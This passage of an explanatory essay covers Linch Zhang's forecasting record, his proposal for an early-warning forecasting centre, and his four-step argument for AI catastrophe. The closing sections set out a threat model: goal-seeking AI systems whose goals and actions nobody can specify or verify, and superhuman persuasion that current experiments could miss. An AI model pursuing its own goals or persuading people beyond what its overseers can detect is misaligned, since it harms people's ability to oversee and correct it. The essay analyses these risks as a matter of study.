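# Linch Zhang on forecasting, longtermist research and AI risk strategy

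## Linch Zhang's career and how he forecasts

Linchuan Zhang, who publishes as Linch Zhang, is a forecaster, researcher, grantmaker and essayist. He belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Much of his work concerns longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. People read Zhang on these subjects partly because he has made scored public forecasts, researched how forecasting might reduce existential risk, and helped decide which longtermist projects received funding.

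He described his early career in *I'm Linch Zhang, an amateur COVID-19 forecaster and generalist EA. AMA* (2020), an online question-and-answer session. He studied economics and mathematics as an undergraduate, interned in data science at Impossible Foods, a maker of plant-based meat, and worked as a software engineer at Google. In early March 2020, with very little training in epidemiology, he began forecasting on Metaculus, a website where members of the public put probabilities on future events. He later became a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the EA movement. His author page there, *Linchuan Zhang*, lists a review of cost estimates for cultured meat and two posts on forecasting, one of which mentions his proposal for an early-warning forecasting centre.

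By about 2023 he was raising money for the Long-Term Future Fund, as shown by updates on his profile at the charity-funding site Manifund (*Linch Zhang*), and he served as one of the fund's managers. The managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back and closing the fund. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, launched a successor the same day, 11 August 2026, according to the EA Forum's entry *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Forethought's *Linch Zhang*, a profile from before the closure, lists him as a visiting scholar at that research organisation. He also writes The Linchpin, a newsletter he started on 2 July 2025. In *Surprising but Inevitable* (2026) he reported 1,000 subscribers and about 100,000 readers after six months, and mentioned a half-finished essay that would make the simplest possible case for AI danger.

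The AMA is mostly about judgmental forecasting, which means using human judgment, rather than a formal model alone, to put probabilities on future events. A single forecast is hard to grade, because a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance may still have been right about the 70% if it doesn't happen. One way to address this is to check calibration across many forecasts: events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak standard, since someone who forecasts the local average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated but little help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella today. Forecasters therefore also use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if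 it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

### What eleventh place can show

When Zhang opened the AMA on 30 June 2020, he ranked 11th among more than 1,000 forecasters on Metaculus's COVID-19 questions. Peter Hurford, a reader, asked what made him better than the forecasters ranked below him. Zhang replied that he did not think he was better than all of them, and that he would not be surprised if he was better than some of the people above him.

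One reason was that there were too few questions to tell skill from luck near the top of the table, and the questions were not independent, because the same underlying bet often decided several of them. The ranking also rewarded activity as well as accuracy. Zhang thought every leaderboard has to do this, since otherwise the top ten places go to people who were overconfident and right on a handful of questions, but it means that an excellent forecaster who answered only a few COVID-19 questions would be nowhere near the top. Finally, anyone who picks the leaderboard afterwards can make a forecaster look better or worse. Zhang was outside the top 50 on Metaculus as a whole, which he blamed on having joined only four months before, and outside the top 20 in some COVID-19 tournaments, though above tenth in others.

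Zhang's own example of what separates people near the top was one forecaster at 90% where others were at 80%. An illustrative calculation, which is not his, estimates how many questions it would take to detect that difference. Suppose each event in a long series has a true probability of 90%. A forecaster who says 90% every time has an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, while one who says 80% every time has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.10. The first forecaster scores better by 0.03 when the event happens and worse by 0.17 when it does not, so her average lead is 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.06. After *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.06/√*n*. The lead reaches two standard errors when √*n* = 12, after about 144 questions.

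The Li Wenliang tournament, the largest on the virus at the time, ran on Metaculus from late February to early June 2020. It had around 52 questions, and the forecaster Lukas Gloor won it. With 52 independent questions of the kind just described, the better forecaster's expected lead is about 1.2 standard errors, and the worse forecaster finishes ahead about one time in seven. The result is less reliable if the questions are correlated. If the leads on any two questions have a correlation of only 0.05, 52 questions provide about as much information as 15 independent ones, and adding more questions of the same kind could never raise that number above 20.

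By the same arithmetic, leaderboards are more reliable when the gap in skill is wide. The number of independent questions needed is 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the true probability and *d* is the worse forecaster's error. Someone who says 70% when the truth is 90% can be identified as worse after 36 questions. This fits Zhang's use of rankings as a rough test of minimal competence. He advised against trusting forecasters below the 50th percentile in the relevant field, and perhaps those below the 90th, unless there were strong reasons to do so. For finer distinctions, he cited the poker player Liv Boeree's remark that professionals judge skill better by the respect of their peers than by winnings, which are very noisy. Peer approval has its own distortions, and it favours people who explain themselves in public. Zhang made a similar observation when he said he could not tell how the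 silent forecasters above him were thinking.

Zhang thought that, at worst, he could be moderately confident that he was somewhat above average at medium-term predictions about a new pandemic. His best guess was that his rank reflected more skill than that, and that a good part of it would carry over to other subjects.

### Habits and mistakes

When Hurford asked again, this time for tips, Zhang instead explained why he had a higher rating than most people below him. He had probably answered more questions, and in March and April he had also updated his forecasts faster. He cited academic findings that activity is among the strongest predictors of accuracy. He was also competitive and cared about scoring well, which many forecasters do not. Some only want a public record of their predictions, or want to become humbler by seeing themselves be wrong. He knew more facts about COVID-19 than most,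 but thought people exaggerated the value of that.

He also claimed a stronger feel for odds. To him, 17%, or odds of one to five, felt very different from 20%, or one to four. He added that this might be arrogance, because he lacked the data to check it on real predictions. By the formula above, if the true probability is one in six, about 2,000 independent questions must resolve before the Brier score separates a forecaster who says one in six from one who says 20%, so nobody could know after four months of forecasting whether they had this ability.

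When he was working most intensely, around late April and early May, Zhang was following the course of the disease, the policies and the flaws in the data for about 20 countries, and reading nearly every decent paper on fatality rates. He usually worked from a few notes and a simple calculator, and thought the forecasters ranked above him were more inclined to build small mathematical models. Ryan Carey asked him about the relative importance of climate, behaviour and the share of people infected. Zhang replied that he was about 90% sure that, for the next few weeks, the best predictors by far were high-level facts such as how many people were infected now and how fast that number was growing. For two months ahead or more, he was about 85% sure that behaviour dominated, including both government measures and private caution. As evidence, he compared East Asia with Latin America. East Asia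 had started with more infections, and he judged the two regions similar in wealth and household size and not far apart in season, yet by the end of April their epidemics looked very different. He thought seasonality probably mattered too and guessed that it cut transmission by about 25%, but said that studying it had left him confused.

Forecasters call this sort of reasoning an outside view. They start from how similar cases went and require good evidence before treating the present case as special. If 20 countries had curves of a certain shape, Zhang wanted a reason to expect a different shape in the next one. People in many countries say theirs will be different, so he gave that claim almost no weight. The method failed on Japan and, he thought, perhaps on Pakistan. He also warned that it is easy to pick a flattering set of comparison cases by accident.

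Nuño Sempere asked Zhang whether his mistakes had a common thread. Zhang said a true pattern was hard to find, but he guessed that many of them were emotional rather than technical. He had doubled down against contrary evidence. He had updated too little out of arrogance, been wrong, and then updated too much on minor news. He had also changed a forecast after a conversation because ignoring the other person seemed rude, not because the argument had persuaded him. If his guess is right, forecasters gain more by examining their own emotional reactions than by learning statistics or collecting facts.

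This is plausible, and the forecaster David Manheim replied that his own calibration slips when he feels invested in the answer. But Zhang's account is thin evidence, because he gave no tally of his errors, and a person looking back on a bad forecast may remember being stubborn more easily than making a wrong assumption about test data. In another answer, Zhang supplied a way to check part of it without introspection. A forecaster whose number goes from 20% to 80%, back to 20%, up to 75% and down to 40% in a single day probably never believed the 20%. A forecaster could look through the record and count swings like that, as well as forecasts that did not change when the news did.

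Zhang's advice to beginners was mainly to forecast a lot and then review the results. He thinks practice helps most when the questions are close to what the person cares about, resolve quickly and are easy to grade, though few questions meet all these criteria. Early COVID-19 questions came close because they mattered and resolved within days or weeks, and the competition was surprisingly weak. He started with questions two to eight weeks ahead and moved on to longer ones. He avoided elections and financial markets, where others were already good, and the few times he tried economic indicators he did even worse than he had expected. His record therefore comes from questions he chose because they were easy and neglected. That was a sensible choice, but it is another reason to be cautious about applying his rank to harder subjects.

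### Whether to follow other forecasters

Zhang credited his rating partly to having little "epistemic humility", in the narrow sense of being willing to change his mind because of arguments he finds implausible, just because other people believe them. Thomas Kwa asked him what he does when an expert or prediction market much stronger than he is disagrees with him. Zhang said he was mostly opposed in principle to updating strongly on other people's predictions, and arguably to updating on them at all, because he feared information cascades.

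In a cascade, people copy one another until their agreement carries hardly any information. Suppose one forecaster posts 80%. A second has evidence pointing to 60% but sees the first number and posts 75%. A third sees two people near 80% and joins them. An onlooker sees three forecasters agree, but their agreement mostly reflects what the first one knew. Copying can remove most of the benefit of averaging many forecasts. If 100 forecasters have independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is a tenth of one forecaster's, but if copying gives the errors a correlation of 0.25, it is about half.

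But there is a simple argument for deferring to other forecasters. When several people forecast the same event, the Brier score of their average forecast is never worse than the average of their scores. If one says 60% and another says 90% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085, while their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625 (lower is better). A forecaster who has no special reason to disagree with the crowd will usually do better by moving toward it. The argument is stronger when the other party has a better record, because the disagreement is then evidence that the forecaster has missed something. Someone who knows little about a topic and sees that the community forecast is below 10% does not become more independent by forecasting 20% to reflect that ignorance.

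The two arguments can both be right because they apply to different roles. A forecaster whose number goes into an average helps the group by keeping that number independent, though her own score suffers somewhat, while someone who has to act on a probability wants the best available number, which includes what others know. Zhang made nearly this distinction himself. He said that if he were making decisions, or speaking for forecasters to the people who make them, he might present the wider community's view or point to particular experts. He also deferred more in practice than he did in principle. He deferred to the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight on the 2020 American election because he trusted its model, and he thought it was rare to hold a strong private view that conflicted with that of a clearly better predictor, partly because an expert's statement was often days or weeks old by the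 time he read it. He admitted that he was probably worse than many EA Forum users at choosing which experts to follow.

This still conflicts somewhat with his wish to score well, since a competitor who refuses to learn from better forecasters' numbers gives up points. A group can avoid most of the conflict by having each member write down one forecast before seeing anyone else's and another afterwards, then averaging the first forecasts and using the second to guide decisions.

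### From a number to a useful forecast

In the AMA's introduction Zhang had listed "why pure accuracy is overrated" among the topics he hoped to discuss, and JP Addison took him up on it. Part of Zhang's answer was that most people picture forecasting as the production of good answers to well-defined questions, which is the stage that leaderboards rank, while much of the value arises before and after. He described the whole process in six steps:

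1. Notice an uncertainty that bears on a decision and that a number could describe. Many assumptions never get this far, because nobody recognises them as assumptions.
2. Collect the data that give the forecast its context. He was unsure exactly where in the order this belongs.
3. Operationalize the uncertainty, that is, turn it into a precise question that someone can later score.
4. Make the forecast.
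5. Make it useful, by publicising it to the people who decide or by working with a client until the client understands both the number and its implications. Sometimes this reveals that the question was the wrong one and sends everybody back to the start.
6. Evaluate the result once the outcome is known.

William Kiely asked whether writing good questions matters more than answering them well. Zhang agreed that it does at the margin, because he thought a lack of skill in operationalizing questions held back useful forecasts more than a lack of forecasting skill did. He also thought there was more forecasting talent than people able and willing to use it, and he could not explain why.

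Zhang also argues that, beyond a certain baseline, a forecast's accuracy has to be weighed against its clarity and the effort it takes. A team that spends a week refining one probability cannot spend that week on twenty other questions, and a client may prefer twenty decent answers. A client may also be unable to tell from a bare number what to do. Zhang's example was the stock market, whose prices are extremely accurate in one sense, but it takes great effort to work out from them how much to fear a recession or a famine. Accuracy still matters, because a quick, clear forecast helps nobody if it is wrong. His claim is about where additional work does the most good, and he bases it on his experience rather than on any measurement of what clients did with their forecasts.

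Mark Xu, another reader, raised a harder problem that better communication does not solve. His example was people deciding how strictly to quarantine in 2020. That decision depended on how bad COVID-19 would be, but forecasters replaced that question with ones about case counts, death rates and the date of a vaccine. Xu wrote that by the time a question is specific enough to forecast, most of what he cared about seems to have been lost. He linked this to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as the target.

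Manheim described the same tension in an exchange about question-writing. A good question must address what the asker wants to know and have an indisputable outcome, but these requirements often conflict. People cared about total infections, but confirmed cases were much easier to count. Excess deaths are closer to the harm that matters, but forecasting them also requires guessing whether lockdowns change the number of fatal car accidents and whether they suppress influenza. Antibody surveys have problems with sampling and test accuracy, and the data may not exist when the question closes.

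Zhang did not reply to Xu in the thread, but one of his remarks on evaluation offers a partial answer. If people trust the evaluator to judge fairly, the question can be looser and so stay closer to the original concern. Xu asked about a related method, having forecasters predict what a panel of experts will say about a question some years later. Both methods keep more of the question's meaning but lose some of the protection of strict scoring, because forecasters must predict the judges as well as the world. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile when the asker and the evaluator are the same person or know each other well, but it is much harder to justify on a public leaderboard with a thousand strangers.

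In the AMA, Ben Millwood, who was in Hong Kong while the people he loved were in the United Kingdom, asked how to judge when it would be safe to see them again. Zhang had spent four months forecasting the pandemic and ranked 11th at it, but he replied that he had neither a good general model nor any specific insight, and named three people with thoughts on the British situation. Millwood's decision depended on travel, on the health of particular people and on how much risk they would accept. A forecaster could have put numbers on some of that only after somebody had done the earlier steps on Zhang's list.

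## Using forecasts to prepare for catastrophes

By March 2022 Zhang was working at Rethink Priorities and had turned from making forecasts to asking what longtermists should use them for. On 14 March he published two companion posts, *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (2022) and *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future* (2022). Most forecasting, inside and outside EA, is short-range, which Zhang defines as about one week to three years ahead. But people explaining why forecasting matters to longtermists mostly appeal to long-range forecasting, more than ten years ahead and often much further. The posts address this mismatch, since it is not obvious how skill at short-range forecasting, such as predicting next month's case counts, helps someone who cares about the next thousand years.

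Longtermists could try to get better at long-range forecasting, which Zhang called "the dream". But he did not know whether people can do it well, whether existing methods suit it, or how to tell quickly whether a new method was working. He therefore looked for a use of short-range forecasting that would be valuable even if long-range forecasting never worked. A catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term future would still begin at a particular time, and shortly before then, estimating its probability would be a short-range forecasting problem. A good forecast would give people lead time, the time between a warning and the point when it is too late to act.

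Zhang's example is a version of COVID-19 that kills everyone it infects. With two or three weeks of lead time, he expected most people in EA who work on biosecurity, and many who don't, to drop everything else. Some would isolate themselves, and some would try to warn friends in government. A few weeks could matter so much because, if each case infects four more people five days later and nobody intervenes, new cases grow about 50-fold in two weeks and more than 300-fold in three.

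### How the centre would work

Zhang modelled the centre on a hedge fund, which turns large amounts of information into fairly accurate prices. The centre would produce probabilities instead. Once mature, it would employ 50 to 1,000 people, recruited as hedge funds recruit, for general intelligence and quantitative skill, or on their forecasting records. Most would build data feeds, read news, write precise questions or work with the people who use the forecasts, rather than forecast themselves. Zhang expected any real organisation to look very different, and gave these details so that critics would have something specific to criticise.

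In his pandemic example, long before any outbreak, a "Cold Team" estimates the chance that a pandemic with 100% fatality will occur in the next year, and the chances of narrower versions, such as one that starts in China or in Wuhan. It revisits each question every 3 to 12 months. A "Signal Team" watches the news and the data. If it notices an unusual number of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, or laboratory researchers falling ill, it tells its colleagues which probabilities ought to change. A "Hot Team" then revises the numbers, ideally within 24 hours. If the threat still looks serious, the centre assigns more staff to it. Once the combined probability passes a threshold chosen in advance, the centre privately alerts people who can act, such as the funder Open Philanthropy, and keeps sending them new forecasts.

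The threshold only works if the centre has defined the event. Zhang's provisional definition was a disease that has infected more than 1,000 people, kills everyone it infects, has no known cure and has an R0 above 4, meaning each case infects more than four others on average when nobody is immune. The definition would be hard to apply early in an outbreak, because nobody knows the fatality rate of a new disease until enough patients have recovered or died. It also leaves out a disease that kills 60% of the people it infects, which would surely justify an alert.

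### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a certain catastrophe happens once in 1,000 years and a team checks for it every week. The check catches 90% of real cases and gives a false alarm in one week out of 1,000, which are generous assumptions for any warning system. Over 1,000 years, or about 52,000 weeks, the team can expect about 52 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is less than 2%.

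A fast second team can improve this a great deal. Suppose it examines every alarm within a day and confirms 90% of the real ones. The results depend on how many false alarms it manages to reject:

| | Real catastrophes flagged in 1,000 years | False alarms in 1,000 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly check alone | 0.90 | 52 | 1.7% |
| Second team rejects 95% of false alarms | 0.81 | 2.6 | 24% |
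| Second team rejects 99% of false alarms | 0.81 | 0.5 | 61% |

This is the case for having Hot Teams as well as Signal Teams. But the second check raises the share of real catastrophes the centre misses from 10% to 19%. It also has to be fast, or it will use up the lead time, and it has to rely on different evidence. If both teams trust the same mistaken hospital report, the second will confirm the first one's error.

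For a single danger, even the weekly check alone would give a false alarm only about once in 19 years, which most people could tolerate. But Zhang's centre would watch many dangers. With 50, the check would produce two or three false alarms a year, and people who had stopped other work to respond to the first few might ignore the next.

### Why a private firm

Zhang likes prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and he thought large ones would improve on the status quo. But he expected them to waste a lot of forecasters' time, because many people do the same work separately. He pointed out that very few companies organise their staff as a market. He guessed that a firm works better than a market when there are fewer than about 1,000 forecasters, and that at a much larger scale a market may be the only way to avoid bureaucratic bloat. A commenter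 added that markets have trouble getting started, since people won't put much money into one until they are confident of getting useful answers at a reasonable cost.

He also wanted the forecasts to be private by default. Forecasters who study the worst pandemics may find information that would help somebody cause one. The centre could publish less sensitive forecasts later, but it could not take back anything it had published. Secrecy would also preserve what Zhang called an "epistemic edge", meaning that altruistic people would know important things before others did. He did not discuss the drawback that outsiders cannot check a secret record. An official who receives a sudden alert from the centre would have little reason to believe it unless the centre had already released enough old forecasts to show that its probabilities are reliable.

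He outlined three variants:

- **An intelligence arm.** Civilians would analyse publicly available data and supply the forecasters with better evidence. Governments might see this as a threat, and Zhang's best guess was that their attention would do more harm than good.
- **A crisis response unit.** Most of its members would work very part-time until an emergency. Zhang thought EA had wasted its foresight before. Some members saw COVID-19 coming and bought masks and food, but very few bet against the relevant stocks or did much to limit the crisis. Some also foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine, yet nobody planned the evacuation of EA members there until the war had begun.
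- **A home inside a government, probably the American one.** Forecasts would then have a government's power behind them. But earlier attempts to interest governments in forecasting had brought limited success, EA would lose control of the questions, and the government might use the forecasts against other countries. He thought the drawbacks were probably larger than the benefits.

### Other uses, and a doubt about spreading the skill

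In the companion post, Zhang described uses of forecasting that do not need a new institution. A researcher can give forecasters the parts of a problem that have clear answers, since they may predict better than she does and their time usually costs less. He rated this moderately valuable and very easy to try. Rethink Priorities had already worked with Metaculus on a tournament about nuclear risk. Funders could ask forecasters to predict how evaluators will judge a project five years after it receives a grant, though he thought the software and evaluation methods were not ready. Tournaments can train and test people who may also turn out to be good at research or grantmaking.

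Forecasts could also help with outreach. If people with excellent public forecasting records assign substantial probabilities to existential risks, students and officials have a reason to take those risks seriously without trusting EA. Zhang added the condition that the forecasters' estimates must not look crazy to longtermists. If the estimates were very low, outsiders would have an equally good reason to worry less.

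He was much less sure about teaching forecasting to society at large. He gave it about a 60% chance of being net positive, by which he meant the chance that he would think so after about 1,000 hours of thought, using only facts easy to find online in early 2022. He again worried about eroding the epistemic edge of people who care about existential risk. They already seem unusually interested in forecasting, and it may be easier to improve average forecasters than the best ones, so mass training could help everyone else catch up, including people with worse aims. For comparison, he gave a little more scientific progress only about a 35% chance of being net positive.

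A commenter put the figure for forecasting at 80–90% and suggested that the answer depends partly on how much reducing existential risk requires cooperation with other institutions, whether wanting to prevent an AI disaster or a pandemic takes especially altruistic values, and whether people who work to improve their judgment also tend to be trustworthy. The higher number seems better supported for pandemics. Almost nobody wants one, and governments control the borders, hospitals and laboratories, so their competent help is worth more than an edge over them. The doubt has more force for AI because, as a reply in the thread explained, officials who hear that a technology is both powerful and dangerous may focus mostly on its power.

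### Whether there was an edge over COVID-19

Zhang's concern about losing an edge matters only if the edge exists. In *Did LessWrong call covid 19 early* (December 2025), EA Forum user Yarrow Bouchard disputed a popular example of such an edge. LessWrong is the main discussion site of the rationalist community, which overlaps with EA, and some of its members take pride in having spotted the pandemic early. Bouchard found that the site's most prominent early warning to prepare appeared on 28 February 2020. By then, the *New York Times* had reported on 2 February that experts thought a pandemic was likely, the American stock market had fallen about 7.5% between 14 and 25 February, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had warned the public on 25 February of possible severe disruption.

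Zhang had argued with Bouchard under an earlier, nearly identical version of the post, in an exchange that appears in *All of Linch's Comments + Replies*, the EA Forum's feed of his comments. He cited a forecaster's prediction from 24 January 2020, an EA Forum post from 26 January and his own comment from 27 January, and he thought most "normal" people were not following the virus that month. He accused Bouchard of picking data that favoured one side. Zhang agreed that the rationalists had overreached and done worse than officials in Taiwan, and perhaps even than the general public there. But he did not find it credible that they were slower than Western officials or the public in the United States or Europe.

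Bouchard cited polls in response. In a Morning Consult poll of Americans on 24–26 January 2020, 37% were very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. In an Ipsos poll of Canadians on 27–28 January, 49% thought the virus threatened the world, 30% Canada, and 16% themselves and their families. Zhang replied that he found the polls much stronger evidence than Bouchard's other points, but he did not say he had changed his mind.

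A few worried posts in late January prove very little, since the polls show that millions of other people were worried too. But it takes no effort to tell a pollster that you are concerned, and Bouchard acknowledged that respondents had also given surprisingly high answers about Ebola and Zika. Nobody polled LessWrong's users at the time, so they can't be compared directly with the people who were polled. Dated probabilities would be better evidence than either posts or polls.

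A commenter on Bouchard's post mentioned Dominic Cummings, then one of the most powerful people in the British government, who credited the rationalists with convincing him that the country had to change its COVID-19 policy. Another commenter replied that Cummings happened to read rationalist writing, so his case is evidence that the rationalists had access to him, not that they had better judgment. That seems right about foresight, but getting access to people like Cummings would be a large part of an early-warning centre's job.

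### What anyone would do with a warning

The main criticism in the comments on *Early-warning Forecasting Center* concerned the value of lead time. One reader wrote that Zhang had mostly described how to improve short-range forecasting and had given little evidence that it was useful. The reader wanted to know which other questions deserved forecasts, what useful actions the extra time would make possible, and how much those actions were worth. Those answers would let someone estimate whether the centre justified its cost. Another commenter defended Zhang for examining one case in depth. The critic agreed that the case was a good one to examine but said Zhang had only asserted its usefulness.

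Zhang conceded that the title described the post poorly, and summarised the post as an argument from one extended hypothetical example. Reviewers had raised the problem before publication, but he had not thought of a better title and decided not to wait. He later changed the title, which addressed the complaint about presentation but not the questions about actions and their value.

Those questions matter more because most alarms would be false. In the illustration above, responding to every alarm from the weekly check is worthwhile only if, in a real catastrophe, the response prevents harm worth about 59 times its cost. After a second team has rejected 95% of the false alarms, the figure falls to about four. Phone calls to officials might meet even the higher threshold, while asking hundreds of people to abandon their jobs might not meet the lower one. Zhang's short list of responses does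 not distinguish between them by cost.

As a step toward testing his own argument, Zhang paid Sage, a forecasting consultancy, to write precise questions about the points the post depended on. When someone later asked about the results, he said that Sage had produced some questions but he had never got around to reviewing them.

The closest thing to the centre Zhang had imagined was Sentinel, founded by Nuño Sempere and Rai Sur. Sempere had questioned Zhang about his mistakes in the 2020 AMA, and in their 2024 funding memo the founders recommended Zhang's post as further reading. Sentinel combines a foresight team with an emergency response team, much like Zhang's second variant, but it was far smaller than he had imagined. In 2024 it had 4 people on foresight and 10 on response, and its basic budget request was about $346,000 a year. The forecasters used language models to help them go through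 roughly two million news items a week.

Sempere and Sur reported that early sceptics wanted them to stick to forecasting and leave the response to others. They admitted that the response team was unproven, but argued that it could act sooner if it worked beside the forecasters. One of their inspirations was VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that tracked where Americans could get COVID-19 vaccines and did it better than official systems. VaccinateCA is good evidence that private citizens can be useful in a crisis, but weaker evidence that working beside forecasters would let them act sooner, because it began when everyone already knew about the pandemic.

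Sentinel was still publishing weekly forecasts in 2026. On 20 April, Sempere (2026) reported in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* that its forecasters saw a 14% chance (range 5% to 25%) of a cyberattack or cyber campaign causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year. They gave a 55% chance that ships would pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz for more than a month before 3 November. Publishing these forecasts lets outsiders check Sentinel's record, though it means giving up some of the secrecy that Zhang wanted. Many of the questions also resolve within a year, so forecasters get practice and feedback that they couldn't get from a once-in-1,000-years catastrophe.

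### The missing warning signs for AI

Zhang thought the centre might matter even more for AI than for pandemics, but he could not say what it should forecast. He wrote that nobody in 2022 knew the clearest early signs of a pivotal moment in AI, such as a point of no return. He hoped that researchers would be much less confused within ten years. The centre could grow in the meantime, so that trained staff would be ready when researchers identified the right questions. The plan fails if the pivotal moment comes before then.

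In comments on the EA Forum in 2026, Zhang argued that experiments on how well AI systems change people's minds give very little ability to predict when AI will become superhumanly persuasive. Real persuasion is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, for practical and ethical reasons, and an experiment can easily understate or overstate the effect in ordinary life. AI companies also put less effort into persuasion than into skills such as coding, so a sudden jump should not be surprising once they try harder.

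He contrasted this with software, where the evaluation group METR plots the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. He thought that graph had many problems but still captured something real, and that persuasion research had nothing close to it. He doubted that current methods would detect superhuman persuasion even after it arrived, and he did not expect today's results to show what it would look like. In a 2026 experiment by Hackenburg, AI systems beat expert human debaters in single sessions by producing a large number of facts, and Zhang found it implausible that a truly superhuman persuader would work the same way. If he is right, a Signal Team could check these studies every week and still miss the arrival of superhuman persuasion.

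Forecasters who have a good graph must still decide how far to extend it. Zhang discussed this in another comment from 2026, about growth that looks exponential but will eventually level off. Someone who always predicts that the trend will continue for one more period will be wrong exactly once, while someone who always predicts that it is about to break will be right exactly once. If the break comes in the last of 20 periods, the first forecaster is right 19 times and the second gives 19 false alarms. This is a good reason to bet on continuation in any one period, but the 19 successes don't show when the break will come. titotal, another forum user, warned that people may wrongly conclude from such a record that the trend will last forever. Zhang has also written that working out when the transition will happen is very valuable, if one can do it.

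A trend can also speed up. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared AI forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that his own "continuation of trend" figures for the end of 2026 had been too low. AI experts had also underestimated progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical events, had underestimated it most, along with the general public. These errors emerged well within the three years that Zhang counts as short-range. He proposed a centre that would hire on forecasting records, and it would have recruited many of its staff from among the superforecasters.

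## His four-step case that AI could end in catastrophe

The poor record of AI forecasters is part of Zhang's own argument about where the technology may lead. He made that argument in February 2026, when he finished his essay on the simplest case for AI danger and published it as *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026). The steps are:

1. The largest technology companies are building AI that will become better than humans at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks.
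2. Many of these systems will be goal-seeking, meaning that they will plan and act to bring about outcomes rather than only answer questions.
3. Nobody can specify what such systems will want or verify what they will do. Developers can only grow and shape them, and hope the shaping holds.
4. This can all end very badly.

In a companion post (2026), Zhang wrote that existing introductions to the subject had too much detail, relied on complicated analogies or spent their time on objections that only insiders had heard. Many also used jargon, sounded like science fiction or stopped to explain how they differed from other people's arguments. He thought he had only partly avoided these faults. His piece still contained some jargon and some replies to insiders' objections, and it ran to about 2,500 words when he had aimed for 1,000 to 1,200. Even at that length, he left out several objections that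 readers had raised to an earlier draft.

### Whether AI will surpass people at most tasks

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have all said they want to build human-level or superhuman AI, and Zhang expected them to spend hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars on it. Ambition and money don't guarantee success, so the first step depends mostly on the trend in AI capabilities. Seven years before the essay, language models could barely string sentences together. Progress has also become more general, with the same systems improving at many tasks at once.

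Zhang added that all but the most bullish forecasters had "systematically and dramatically" underestimated this progress. One of his examples was a 2022 survey in which the median AI researcher did not expect AI to write simple Python functions until 2027. A LessWrong reader pointed out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, could already do this in 2021. The researchers may have had something harder in mind or not known what existing tools could do. Either way, the example is weak evidence about their ability to foresee progress.

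The forecasts that Todd scored in October 2026 are better evidence. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one of those in September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that AI would not complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability until the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

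But the errors were not always large. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. Respondents predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The most bullish forecasters expected too much progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd found that company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Zhang was right about the usual direction of the errors, but their size varied widely by question and forecaster.

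His list of AI abilities is out of date. In February 2026, he rated AI as equal or nearly equal to skilled professionals at coding, competition mathematics, urban driving and some kinds of writing, but slightly worse than people at most tasks, especially physical ones such as folding laundry. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters on that test. By October, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. These gains are all in work people do at a computer, and Todd noted that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. The first step is therefore still a prediction, but the evidence for it is stronger than when Zhang wrote.

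He did not say when he expected it to come true. In a footnote, he wrote that he had thought about AI timelines much more than most people in the field and still believed the right attitude was to be "highly confused" about exact dates, which could be three years away or 30. He thought this confusion made the matter more urgent, if anything. That is true if the alternative is being confident that the date is distant. Someone who considers every date between three and 30 years away equally likely sees about a 26% chance of it happening in the next ten years, while someone sure that it will take 25 years sees none. But anyone who had been sure of three years should feel less urgency after becoming confused.

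People who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive can bet on it. When Yarrow Bouchard put the chance of it arriving within a decade at much less than 0.05%, Zhang asked whether Bouchard would bet. Someone who holds that belief should be willing to risk $1,000 to win $1. Bouchard accepted in principle but doubted that such a bet would be legal or that the loser would pay.

In the comments on Zhang's draft, Vasco Grilo offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. He asked whether Zhang could see a bet that would benefit them both, given that Grilo could invest the money and Zhang could take out a loan. Zhang replied that the bets he had seen Grilo post seemed rather disadvantageous to the other side. This was good for Grilo, who had found takers, but it made Zhang pessimistic about finding a deal they would both like. In such bets the sceptic often pays first and collects more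 later, because money may be of little use to the other person after superhuman AI arrives. The bet then resembles a loan, which is attractive to the other person only if the terms are better than a bank's. Zhang's refusal is therefore weak evidence about his sincerity, especially since somebody who thinks 30 years is possible may not disagree with Grilo by much.

### Whether the systems will have goals

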